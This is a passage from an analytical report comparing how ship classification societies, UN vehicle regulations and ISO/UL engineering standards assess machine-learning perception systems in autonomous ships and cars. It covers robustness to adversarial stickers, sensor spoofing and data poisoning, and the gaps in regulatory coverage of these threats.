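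These rules require evidence about learned behaviour, and they bind the owner. ABS says that training and test data must be independent but have "similar statistical properties". Independence prevents a model from passing by memorising its training images, but because the data must be similar, a model trained mostly on large ships in daylight may face much the same scenes in the test. This limits what the basic evaluation can reveal. The wider simulations that could expose such a gap in the training data are compulsory for the learned model only at high risk.

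The sections on data analytics and testing do not require adversarial tests. For cyber resilience, ABS relies on rules that incorporate E26 and E27. Its appendix of major hazards lists cyber threats and sensor failures, but not a working sensor that receives false signals.

The testing section lets ABS demand extra tests whenever it thinks them necessary, and it requires applicants to look for unintended effects when all the systems work together. This requirement covers the integration that Bureau Veritas left out. A surveyor could use it to check what a collision-avoidance system does when AIS shows a ship that radar and cameras cannot find.

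### Rules for uncrewed craft and DNV's flexible approach

Under its 2024 requirements, ABS considers fully autonomous and unmanned vessels case by case. In December 2026, it published separate requirements for uncrewed craft under 500 gross tonnage (Schuler, 2026, *ABS Rolls Out Classification Requirements for Unmanned Surface Vessels*). These goal-based requirements cover structure, machinery, autonomous functions and safe fallback. Owners of craft under 24 metres can choose independent certification instead of class. Larger uncrewed ships, such as a cargo ship of 5,000 gross tonnage, are still considered case by case.

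DNV, the Norwegian society, takes a looser approach. Its notations for Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships (AROS) have been available since 1 January 2025. According to *DNV*, an Offshore Energy news article on the launch, they cover navigation, engineering, operational and safety functions. The notations also show whether the system is under remote control, supports decisions, or acts with or without supervision, and whether control is on board, ashore or shared. DNV describes them as additional class notations intended to make ships at least as safe as conventional vessels.

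DNV qualifies a system by evaluating whether the system's technologies suit the vessel's intended operation. It follows a guideline based on an IMO circular on alternative designs and acts as an independent verifier for the flag state. The flag and coastal states make the final decision. DNV calls the approach "deliberately flexible" and expects the notations to mature with the technology.

Flexibility is attractive while designs are changing quickly, because a fixed test could favour today's sensors or reward developers for training to the test. But it also makes the result depend more on the assessors' judgement. Some minimum requirements would do little to hold back innovation. For instance, DNV could require a trial with false targets and let the applicant choose how the ship detects them.

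Vogler, Sames and colleagues at DNV argue that qualification makes assurance more repeatable because developers can reuse already qualified technology. Reuse works well for a pump or a communications link, but for a learned detector it makes sense only if the new ship operates in similar conditions and has its cameras in comparable positions.

The table compares the documents on legal force and on the two AI risks.

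| Document | Whom it binds | Does it name learned components? | Does it require adversarial testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau Veritas, machine learning guidance | Nobody | Yes | No, but it suggests such tests |
| Bureau Veritas, cyber rules | Owners of new ships in listed categories, and others who ask for a notation | Not in its headings | Not in its headings |
| ABS, autonomous functions | Owners of ABS-classed vessels with permanently installed functions | Yes | Not in its data analytics or testing sections |
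| ABS, uncrewed craft | Owners who class or certify such craft with ABS | Schuler does not mention them | Schuler does not mention it |
| DNV, AROS notations | Owners who ask for a notation | Offshore Energy does not mention them | Offshore Energy does not mention it |

Bureau Veritas's guidance goes furthest on deception, but it is not binding. Bureau Veritas could change this fairly easily by making its adversarial test a condition of a class notation, with a stated attack size and a pass mark for the worst case. But a single society has little commercial reason to act first, because a shipowner could move to another society. A common requirement through IACS would avoid that problem.

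### What an approval in principle attests

Manufacturers often announce an approval from a classification society long before a ship is ready for class. In November 2026, the Singaporean company ST Engineering announced that DNV had given its AUTONOMAST system an approval in principle under the AROS rules. AUTONOMAST is a kit that converts crewed vessels into uncrewed ones. It combines radar with all-round cameras, and the company says it can avoid obstacles while following the collision regulations.

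An approval in principle is an opinion on a design that may still be incomplete. ABS defines its version as a statement that a novel concept complies with the intent of its rules, subject to conditions that the designer must meet later. DNV's assessment of ST Engineering's AUTONOMAST covered remote supervision, the division of work between people and the system, fallback behaviour and fault handling. Ozberk (2026), in *ST Engineering’s AUTONOMAST Secures DNV Approval in Principle*, reports that DNV confirmed the design's feasibility and found no significant technical barriers to building it.

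That is a much weaker statement than the one on a MASS Safety Certificate. Ozberk warns against reading the approval as permission to operate on every platform and mission. This matters for a conversion kit, which ST Engineering had fitted by 2024 to vessels ranging from 15-metre craft to roll-on/roll-off ships. A large ship has much higher cameras and takes far longer to stop, so a detection range that is safe for a small craft may be too short for it.

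Ozberk's account does not mention training data, error rates or attempts to deceive the sensors. DNV may have examined some of these, but an approval in principle is no evidence that it did.

By 2024, ST Engineering's uncrewed vessels had run for more than 10,000 hours in the busy Singapore Straits, which offers some reassurance. Ozberk does not say whether they had any serious failures. Even if they had none, the 3/n rule would only put the rate of serious failures below about one in 3,300 hours, which is less than five months of continuous running for one vessel. The trials also go back to 2008, so the software has presumably changed a great deal.

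An approval in principle can still lead to a class certificate. ABS (2023) gave an approval to the Saildrone Voyager, a 10-metre uncrewed craft, and issued its class certificate later the same year. The Voyager was the first autonomous craft built to ABS class under its autonomy requirements. In August 2025, ABS (2025) also classed the 20-metre Saildrone Surveyor. An approval in principle can come before the applicant has trained the final model, but the current ABS requirements for class include submitting evaluation results for any learned model and demonstrating the autonomous function to a surveyor.

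## Approval of automated road vehicles

Countries in the 1958 agreement on vehicle rules accept each other's approvals, so a carmaker can choose which authority examines its car, much as a shipowner can move to another classification society. A car that passes a weak check in one country can therefore reach the roads of many others. On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, voted for two instruments on automated driving systems.

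### Two instruments and their dates

UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) is for countries that use type approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, it covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and two categories of light vehicle. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (the GTR) has much the same technical content but comes under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China.

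Despite the vote, R185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) circulated it as a draft on 30 July. It will be adopted and enter into force six months later, about 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the 1958 agreement object by then. A country can accept the regulation but give notice that it will not start applying it on that date. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the wait at roughly one month, which can't be right for R185.

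The GTR has no direct effect on manufacturers. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to begin its own process for putting some or all of the text into national law. A country that decides it can't do so notifies WP.29 and gives the reason.

| Instrument | Subject | Status in December 2026 | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R155 | Cybersecurity | In force since January 2021 | 1958 countries that have taken it up |
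| R156 | Software updates | In force since January 2021 | 1958 countries that have taken it up |
| R157 | Automated lane keeping | In force since January 2021 | 1958 countries that have taken it up |
| R185 | Automated driving systems | Expected in force about 30 January 2027 | 1958 countries that do not opt out |
| GTR No. 26 | Automated driving systems | Established in June 2026 | 1998 countries, through their own laws |
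| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | In force since 2022, amended in 2026 | EU approval authorities |

WP.29 also amended about 90 older regulations so that they still work for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

### From a formula to a safety case

The first UN rule on automated driving, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads while the driver does something else. Some of its requirements are numerical. When a slower car cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision, t, is long enough:

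t > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

Here t is in seconds and v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The 6 is a braking deceleration in metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before full braking. Braking at that rate to remove a speed difference of v uses up v²/12 metres of the gap, a distance the car would close in v/12 seconds without braking. If the automated car is 10 metres per second faster, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or 12 metres. The rule applies only if the other car has been visibly moving across for at least 0.72 seconds.

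An assessor can check this requirement on a test track without knowing whether the detector is a neural network. The requirement therefore covers learned behaviour quite well, but only for cars cutting in. City streets have too many kinds of situation for anyone to write a formula for each.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows type approval of fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, and a footnote gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an example. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate takes about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet that drives two million miles a week at an average of 20 mph would need almost six years, so no manufacturer can demonstrate the rate by driving before approval.

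R185 and the GTR rely even less on fixed numbers. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the two texts depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces the session report. The general standard in both texts is that the system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver.

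The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, supported the GTR but objected to this standard because nobody has defined how to measure it. It also objected to a requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", which no driving system can guarantee. It prefers to rely on the absence of unreasonable risk. The criticism is fair, but "absence of unreasonable risk" has no numerical threshold either.

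GlobalAutoRegs' draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, and no approach is presumed to be better than another. A manufacturer could compare its car's performance with crash statistics, with a mathematical model of an alert driver, or with both, and the two benchmarks can give quite different results.

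### What the manufacturer submits

A company seeking approval for a robotaxi that uses a learned camera detector to find pedestrians must first show that it has a safety management system, meaning the responsibilities and procedures by which it controls risk from development until the last car is retired. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft GTR, notes that this system needs periodic independent audits. The system must also cover suppliers, which for a learned detector could include the firm that labelled the training images. However, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that manufacturers often can't see far down their supply chains.

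An audit of this kind can more easily show that procedures exist than that they work. In July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, negotiators considered a proposal to change the guidance on safety communication so that it referred only to the existence of communication channels, rather than to "effective communication channels". Another proposal made a similar change for staff training. An auditor using the proposed wording would have less reason to ask whether the people who label images understand their instructions.

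The company then tests the car in simulation, on a track and on public roads. Authorities also assess the simulation, because simulated camera images that are cleaner than real ones will make the detector seem better than it is. The draft GTR required records of the qualifications of people who work on the simulation tools. Test laboratories, by contrast, do not need accreditation, according to draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. If a car crashes during testing, the company must investigate the root cause. If the system contributed, the company must show how it has dealt with the problem before approval. This duty is useful, but the cause may be hard to find if it lies in a network's weights.

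The safety case collects the evidence, describes the system and its operational design domain, and explains how the design controls each hazard. An independent reviewer must assess it, but the draft GTR did not specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants to allow internal reviewers from a separate part of the organisation. That would protect trade secrets, but colleagues trained in the same methods as the developers are more likely to miss the same flaws in the detector.

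Next, the authority examines the safety case and can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. It can also run its own confirmatory tests on a track, on the road or in simulation. Under the GTR, each country decides whether to run these tests. Draft guidance lets the assessor choose scenarios inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it. This choice matters for learned components because it lets the assessor look for failures that the company's own scenarios missed. For the robotaxi, the assessor could include people wearing unusual clothing or pushing large objects.

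### Monitoring after deployment

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its fleet, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authority. The car carries a recorder for automated driving data. In the draft GTR, reportable events included injuries that needed medical attention and damage that required a tow truck. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that a plaster from a pharmacy might count as medical attention, and that a minor knock to a sensor can leave an automated car undrivable.

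Crashes are rare, so regulators also want warning signs that appear more often. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the European Commission presented research on such indicators that used a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time to collision scored 0.832.

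These indicators have the same weakness as the confidence scores in Bureau Veritas's sample log. If the car's detector misses a pedestrian, by chance or because of an adversarial patch, the software may log no near miss. If a crash followed an attack, investigators might attribute it to an ordinary perception error. Monitoring is therefore better at revealing bad decisions about objects the car detected than objects it missed.

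### How far the rules address AI

The drafters discussed AI. In December 2025, two industry associations submitted a paper to clarify a "statement on use of artificial intelligence", which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) links to the draft GTR. But NHTSA's list of the draft's contents and Sidley's longer summary mention no requirements for machine learning, training data or adversarial inputs. Summaries can leave out a clause, so what governments did after the vote is better evidence.

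In October 2026, Japan proposed steps for considering rules on end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does the whole driving task from perception to decision. It raised concerns that the model's decisions are opaque, its behaviour is hard to reproduce and the cause of an accident is hard to find. Negotiators would first identify the issues, then discuss possible requirements, and only then consider amendments. This sequence strongly suggests that R185 did not already have detailed requirements for such models. End-to-end AI is on the work list for the second phase of negotiations, which was due to begin in The Hague on 7 December 2026. The group must deliver its draft proposals by January 2029.

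The omission is partly deliberate. CLEPA, the European association of car parts suppliers, praises the framework as "strictly technology-neutral" in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026). The mandate for the second phase also requires proposals to be technology-neutral, which may limit how specific any rule on neural networks can be.

Several general duties still apply to a learned detector. The system must detect and respond to objects relevant to driving, and the manufacturer must validate it across its operational design domain. An annex lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, so an assessor could reasonably ask how well the detector recognises deer at night. These duties lead to tests of behaviour, and Nolte and colleagues would also start with such tests.

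A separate guidance document is supposed to help authorities apply the duties consistently. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that the guidance creates no new obligations and that WP.29 will not vote on it until March 2027 at the earliest. R185 should have been in force for about two months by then.

Under a proposal for the guidance, a manufacturer could show that its tests are broad enough by considering the operating environment, the car's driving skills, the types of scenario and the traffic rules. According to the proposal, no one of these is enough on its own. None of the four concerns what a trained detector has learned to respond to in an image. A test programme could include pedestrians crossing in rain at night and still omit a particular coat that stops the detector from recognising the wearer, because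 nobody knew that coats affected detection.

For tests that involve human participants, the draft guidance encourages manufacturers to calculate how many people they need. For tests of how the car falls back to a safe state, negotiators removed references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing the sample size, and the manufacturer instead explains why it chose the number of scenarios. Without a calculation, an assessor can't easily tell whether 50 successful runs are good evidence. By the 3/n rule, that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6 percent.

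In September 2026, the United Kingdom listed requirements in R185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. The list concerned the text in general, not AI specifically, but it shows that a duty can look comprehensive without giving an assessor instructions for checking it.

### Attacks under the cybersecurity rule

R155 may offer some protection against adversarial attacks. The manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system. For each vehicle type, it must then identify the critical parts, assess the risks, add protections and test whether they work. New cars in the EU have had to comply since July 2024.

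The manufacturer must consider every threat listed in an annex. Most concern conventional hacking, such as breaking into the company's servers, tampering with software updates or sending malicious messages on the car's internal network. Three concern perception.

One entry in the annex covers false messages received by the vehicle, such as fake satellite-navigation signals or radio messages between cars. In response, the annex requires the vehicle to check that messages are authentic and unaltered. The vehicle can do this for a digitally signed radio message, but not for a laser pulse or a road sign, which carry no signature.

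Another entry in the annex, listed under physical manipulation of the vehicle, covers manipulation of the information that a sensor collects. Its example is a magnet held near a sensor on the gearbox. An assessor could extend the wording to the attack by Sato and colleagues, who used a laser to remove a pedestrian from a lidar's measurements. A manufacturer could reply that the entry is about tampering with the car itself.

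The third entry covers compromised parts and supplies, including software engineered to enable an attack. A neural network with a backdoor fits this description well. But the annex does not mention training data, so an assessor has to recognise that an attacker can use that data to create a backdoor without changing any code.

R155 covers some manipulation from outside the vehicle, but it does not name lidar spoofing or adversarial patches. The manufacturer also has to consider "any other relevant risk", and demonstrations in the past few years make it hard to exclude lidar spoofing. It is less clear whether R155 covers stickers on road signs, because it defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker changes no component of the car. A manufacturer's cybersecurity specialists might treat stickers as an unusual road condition for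 the safety case to cover, while the team writing the safety case leaves them to the cybersecurity specialists, so neither would assess the risk.

The evidence may also be split between authorities, with one issuing the management-system certificate and another the vehicle approval. In September 2026, carmakers' and suppliers' associations opposed a proposal that would make one authority issue both, because it could force companies to have the same management system approved two or three times. That duplication would be a real burden, but an authority that has examined only the vehicle may know little about how the company protects its training data.

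### When a retrained model needs approval

R156 requires a manufacturer to control software updates over a vehicle's life. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether it will affect any approved system, change parameters on which the approval is based, or add functions. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer goes back to the authority, which can extend the approval or require a new one. The software then gets a new identification number, which inspectors can use to check which approved version is in the vehicle.

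In 2022, the UN working party on automated vehicles considered a new version of AI software subject to approval if the software is relevant to type approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records that OICA, the international carmakers' association, agreed. On this view, a retrained pedestrian detector would need approval. A system that kept learning on the road would be harder to fit into the scheme, because its behaviour would change without a new version. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an expert from the International Telecommunication Union suggested in 2023 that the working party consider banning such learning. At the same session, OICA called "poisoned data" a major issue.

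In practice, the manufacturer is the first to judge whether an update matters. This is manageable under R157, where the manufacturer can check whether the car still meets the cut-in formula. Under R185, the approval rests largely on an argument, and it is less clear how much a retrained network must change before the argument fails. The threshold for updates is one of the topics left for the second phase.

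A company can also misjudge an update's effects in good faith. Waymo did not expect the new prediction method in its August 2025 release to affect stops for school buses. An engineer filling in an R156 record for that release might well have written that the update left those stops unchanged.

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would regulate how a company handles data, develops and tests models, and controls changes. Authorities would audit the company, which is meant to avoid both AI tests for individual products and renewed approval of each model update. This would make frequent updates much easier, including ones that fix dangerous faults. But a well-run company can still train a network that performs worse than the previous version, so the audit would need to be combined with another requirement to catch this, such as a fixed set of driving tests for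 every new version.

### The United States and China

No American authority reviews a safety case before a car with ordinary controls goes on sale. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that NHTSA has neither the legal power nor the staff for such a review. Federal law also requires safety standards to be objective and to concern the vehicle's performance, so a duty to write a safety case would not fit easily into such a standard. The Alliance suggests a separate documentation regulation, under which NHTSA would audit the documents without delaying the launch. According to Sidley, the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules.

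NHTSA can set terms in advance when a manufacturer needs an exemption. Under its revised process, NHTSA issues the exemption with an operational authorisation tailored to what the company's system can currently do. The company can start commercial service at once within those terms and ask NHTSA to widen them later. This resembles staged approval of an operational design domain, but only vehicles that do not meet an existing standard need it. A separate exemption for research and demonstrations covered more than 460 imported automated vehicles from 2016 to 2025. American-built vehicles have also been eligible for it since April 2025.

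For other automated vehicles, NHTSA depends on crash reports, investigations and recalls. Until 2021, when it ordered companies to report crashes, it often learned of them from the news or the police. It relaxed some reporting requirements in June 2025, and in 2026 it applied for permission to collect the reports for another three years. The reports have an advantage over a safety case because they record how cars behaved on real roads, whatever the company had claimed. But like any driving record, they are unlikely to show a weakness that only an attacker would trigger.

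Besides starting work on performance requirements, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance in July 2026. The 15 possible chapters include safety management, the safety case, construction zones and advanced testing methods. None has machine learning or cybersecurity in its title. NHTSA is accepting comments until the end of July 2027, so the final guidance will not be ready soon. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the varying state rules with a federal framework.

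In January 2026, China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft UN GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). If those provisions include numerical limits or compulsory tests, China's rule could be stricter than the UN's. The 1998 agreement allows countries to go beyond a global regulation.

### Whether a safety case can cover AI without naming it

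Supporters of technology-neutral rules can make a strong argument that assessors do not need a clause on machine learning to judge learned behaviour. Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its car can stop for pedestrians throughout its operational design domain. An assessor can ask for results on images kept out of training, broken down by lighting, weather and clothing. If the company tested only in daylight, the claim fails for night driving. The company can use voluntary ISO or UL standards to organise its evidence.

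That argument assumes that assessors know what to ask for. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation claims that no country can yet assess safety cases in the depth the GTR envisages, and that the draft did not clearly say what qualifications auditors or independent reviewers need. The association opposes reviews before deployment, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty. Some authorities do have experience. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) cites Japan's first approval of a system that drives without a human fallback. But that system runs small carts at up to 12 km/h along a guide wire, so approving it required little of the expertise needed to judge a neural network in city traffic.

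R185 has a provision on the competencies of approval authorities. When Switzerland asked about it in January 2026, the United Kingdom explained that the provision applies only to the authority that grants the approval. Countries that accept the approval must rely on that authority's expertise. If a few authorities know much more about machine learning than the rest, a careful manufacturer might choose one of them for credibility, but a careless one could choose an authority that asks fewer questions.

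Access to evidence could also be difficult. Sidley's summary suggests that authorities can ask for a lot of evidence, including extra tests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants to limit disclosure to the minimum needed for the assessment, with confidentiality agreements for everyone involved. Companies have good reasons to protect training data and network designs, but an assessor may not know in advance which data will reveal a weakness. A narrow limit would favour requests about problems already suspected.

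The argument is much less convincing for deception. Manufacturers have to address "reasonably foreseeable" situations, but the draft GTR did not explain how to judge what is foreseeable. A pedestrian in fog clearly qualifies, but whether a person with a laser at the roadside does depends on the assessor. A company that leaves attackers out of its safety case can point to its R155 approval, and an assessor who accepts that answer without reading the R155 risk assessment would not find out whether the company had tested its lidar against a laser.

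## Engineering standards for AI in road vehicles

R185 requires a safety case but lets the manufacturer choose the methods used to support it. Manufacturers take many of those methods from voluntary engineering standards, most of them published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Five standards matter most for a robotaxi with a learned camera detector.

| Standard | What it covers | Example of a problem |
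|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | The camera's image chip fails |
| ISO 21448 | Functions that are not good enough, though nothing has broken | The detector can't read signs against a low sun |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity | Someone sends false messages on the car's internal network |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI elements | The training set has few images of damaged signs |
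| UL 4600 | The safety case for a whole autonomous product | The safety case leaves out a hazard |

ISO sells the full texts of these standards. Its free previews include each standard's scope, table of contents and introduction, and engineers who work with the standards have published accounts of the rest.

### How the standards divide the work

ISO 26262 starts with the kind of hazard analysis that Pavlitska and colleagues used. Engineers rate each dangerous event for severity (S1 to S3), exposure to the situation (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3, where C3 is the hardest to control). A table turns the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), and adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is labelled QM (quality management), which means the company's normal quality control is enough.

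If a robotaxi drives past a stop sign into crossing traffic, people could die (severity S3). Cars approach stop signs very often (exposure E4), and the robotaxi has no driver to brake (controllability C3). These ratings add up to 10, so the function needs ASIL D, the level that requires the most rigorous development process. ASIL D does not limit how often the detector may misread a sign.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper points out that ISO 26262 assumes the specified function is safe and covers only deviations from it. If nobody specified that the car should slow down on bad roads, the analysis won't cover potholes. The standard also calls for engineers to fix every error they find,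 which is impossible for perception because some errors always remain.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), calls this kind of weakness a "functional insufficiency" and whatever brings it out a "triggering condition", such as low sun that stops a detector from reading signs. The manufacturer evaluates known hazardous scenarios and then looks for unknown ones. The standard's introduction singles out machine learning as an area where these problems matter.

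ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), sets out processes and a common language for managing the risk of attacks, but it does not prescribe particular technologies or solutions. Pavlitska and colleagues used a method from the standard to rate their sticker attack.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI in safety-related vehicle systems. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which is more provisional than a full ISO standard. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that a trained network comes under ISO/PAS 8800, while conventional code that prepares images for the network stays under ISO 26262, even though both belong to the same AI system.

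Two further documents cover the whole vehicle. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing automated driving systems at SAE levels 3 and 4. At level 3, a person must take over when prompted, and at level 4 the car needs no human fallback within its operational design domain. UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, covers the safety case. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists UL 4600 as the standard for the overarching safety case, with the other standards it surveys supplying narrower parts of the evidence.

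### AI safety requirements and data

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) sets out a lifecycle for AI systems that begins after the hazards of the whole vehicle have been analysed under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or standards such as ISO/TS 5083. Engineers then turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the AI system.

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, work through an example. The authors work for the chip company Qualcomm. Their car offers hands-off driving only on motorways, so it needs a perception module that can tell whether it is on one. The vehicle-level requirement is to check this with diverse sensors. From it, they derive requirements for the module, with numbers chosen for illustration:

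- Its accuracy must fall by less than 1 percent with satellite position errors of up to five metres, noisy images, or light to moderate rain or fog.
- It must classify at least 99 percent of cases correctly by day and night, with no more than one wrong classification in ten hours.
- Its accuracy must not differ by more than 2 percent between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between wet and dry roads.
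- It must calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and start slowing down within 100 milliseconds.

These requirements are much easier to test than "recognise motorways reliably", but their error limits may conflict. At five results a second, the system produces 180,000 in ten hours. If each result counts as a classification, 99 percent accuracy would allow 1,800 errors in that time, but the same requirement allows only one. An assessor would have to ask which limit applies.

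Abbaspour and colleagues compare the module's test results with a target for the whole car, for example at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one wrong classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres. The car would meet the target only if at most one in 1,000 wrong classifications led to an undesired event, so the company also needs evidence about that rate. If the car misses the target, the engineers tighten the requirements, for instance by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85.

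In this example, robustness means resistance to drift, noise and weather. None of the requirements mentions deliberate interference, although someone spoofing satellite signals can shift the reported position by far more than five metres, as happened to the ships near Novorossiysk.

ISO/PAS 8800 has a separate lifecycle for datasets, from requirements and design through verification and validation to maintenance. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it emphasises two-way links between each AI safety requirement and the corresponding dataset requirements. These links restore some of the traceability that a neural network lacks. For example, if a detector must read signs at night, the dataset needs night images of signs. If someone later removes those images, engineers can see which safety requirement the dataset no longer supports.

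Engineers also analyse the dataset for insufficiencies that could make the car unsafe. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) similarly compares published datasets and simulation tools by the scenarios they cover and the safety properties they address. A company that trains on a public dataset could use such a comparison to find scenarios for which it must collect its own images.

### Design, testing and monitoring

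Engineers can design the rest of the car to make a learned component's task easier. Skoglund and colleagues mention narrower operating conditions, additional types of sensor and different algorithms for the same job. The annexes of ISO/PAS 8800 include measures within the AI system, such as robust learning, augmented training data and better-calibrated confidence scores. Sometimes a system still can't meet its requirements, because suitable data are hard to find or it performs poorly in new conditions. Skoglund and colleagues note that engineers may then have to adjust the requirements. This is reasonable if another part of the car provides the lost protection, but an assessor should check that it does.

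Verification tests whether the AI system meets its own requirements, and validation tests whether it does its job safely in the complete vehicle. Skoglund and colleagues list gradient-based search among the AI-specific test methods. It analyses the model to find inputs likely to make it fail. Attackers use much the same mathematics to design adversarial images, so a safety team could look for adversarial weaknesses during normal testing, without waiting for the cybersecurity team to ask.

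Skoglund and colleagues at RISE, a Swedish research institute, tried the combined approach on an AI system that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. A bad estimate can lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, a battery fire. Their design adds a simple conventional monitor that checks voltage and temperature. The monitor comes under ISO 26262 and the estimator under ISO/PAS 8800. They assigned each sensor failure listed in ISO 26262 to either the monitor or the estimator. Several were assigned to the estimator, including outputs that get stuck at a plausible value. They tested robustness by disturbing the sensor inputs. The example shows that the two standards can be used together, but a battery estimator is a much easier case than a camera detector because it has only a few numerical inputs.

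When a test fails, engineers estimate the effect on safety and look for the root cause in the requirements, the data, the model or the development process.

All this evidence goes into an assurance argument, which is a safety case for the AI elements. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes building this argument as work that continues throughout the system's life, not a report written at the end. The specification relies heavily on the argument because ISO states that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk across so many uses of AI. The specification includes an example argument for supervised learning and guidance on evaluating arguments, but each company has to write its own.

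After the car goes on sale, the company collects field data, re-evaluates the argument and acts if the risk has become unacceptable. Abbaspour and colleagues say that a modified AI system needs re-approval before it returns to operation. In ISO/PAS 8800, this re-approval is part of the company's own process, and people outside the company may not see the result. Under R156, by contrast, updates go back to the authority, but only if they affect the type approval.

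### A sticker on a stop sign

Stickers that make a camera detector misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign have worked on some commercial cars and failed on others. A robotaxi with this error could drive into the junction without slowing down.

ISO 26262 assigns the function ASIL D but does little about the misreading, because the camera and computer are working and the network is calculating exactly what its weights specify. ISO 21448's introduction states that such an insufficiency could be considered a systematic fault, but that the measures against it belong in ISO 21448.

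If the sticker is an advert that somebody put there without thinking about cars, ISO 21448 clearly covers it. A table in the standard's introduction includes the functional insufficiencies of AI algorithms in its scope, along with hazards from weather and "passive infrastructure", which would include road signs. But the standard excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. If somebody designed the sticker to deceive cars, a manufacturer can argue that it falls under ISO/SAE 21434 instead.

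The same sticker, causing the same crash, could therefore come under different standards depending on why someone put it there. This is a poor way to divide the engineering work, since the detector needs to read the sign in both cases.

It is also uncertain whether ISO/SAE 21434 covers the sticker, for much the same reason as with R155. But its scope includes the interfaces of a vehicle's electronic systems, so a security engineer could treat the camera as an interface through which an attack arrives. Pavlitska and colleagues cite earlier work that read the standard this way and applied its threat analysis method to traffic-sign attacks. For their own example, a sticker on a vehicle, they recommend adversarial training and better robustness to physical changes, both of which are jobs for the team that trains the network.

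The AI team would follow ISO/PAS 8800 and would know how to handle a requirement to read signs with stickers on them. But it might never receive one, because the safety and security teams may each leave the problem of stickers to the other, as they could under R155. The AI team might still find the weakness through its own robustness tests, though no heading in the ISO/PAS 8800 table of contents mentions cybersecurity or adversarial attacks, and its list of related publications does not include ISO/SAE 21434.

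UL 4600 comes closest to making someone responsible for dealing with the sticker. Pavlitska and colleagues compared nine standards and laws and found that only UL 4600 covers all five of the neural network limitations they studied. They report that it explicitly identifies adversarial vulnerability and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. A safety case that follows UL 4600 should therefore address the sticker, regardless of who put it there or why.

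### Whether any standard sets a threshold for robustness

None of the five standards appears to set a minimum share of altered signs that a detector must read correctly. ISO 21448 calls for acceptance criteria, but the manufacturer specifies them. Abbaspour and colleagues list the principles the manufacturer can use, such as being at least as safe as a competent human driver or reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable. ISO/PAS 8800 covers how to choose metrics and thresholds but sets no general threshold. Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate a risk and decide what to do about it, and under UL 4600 the developer justifies its own claims.

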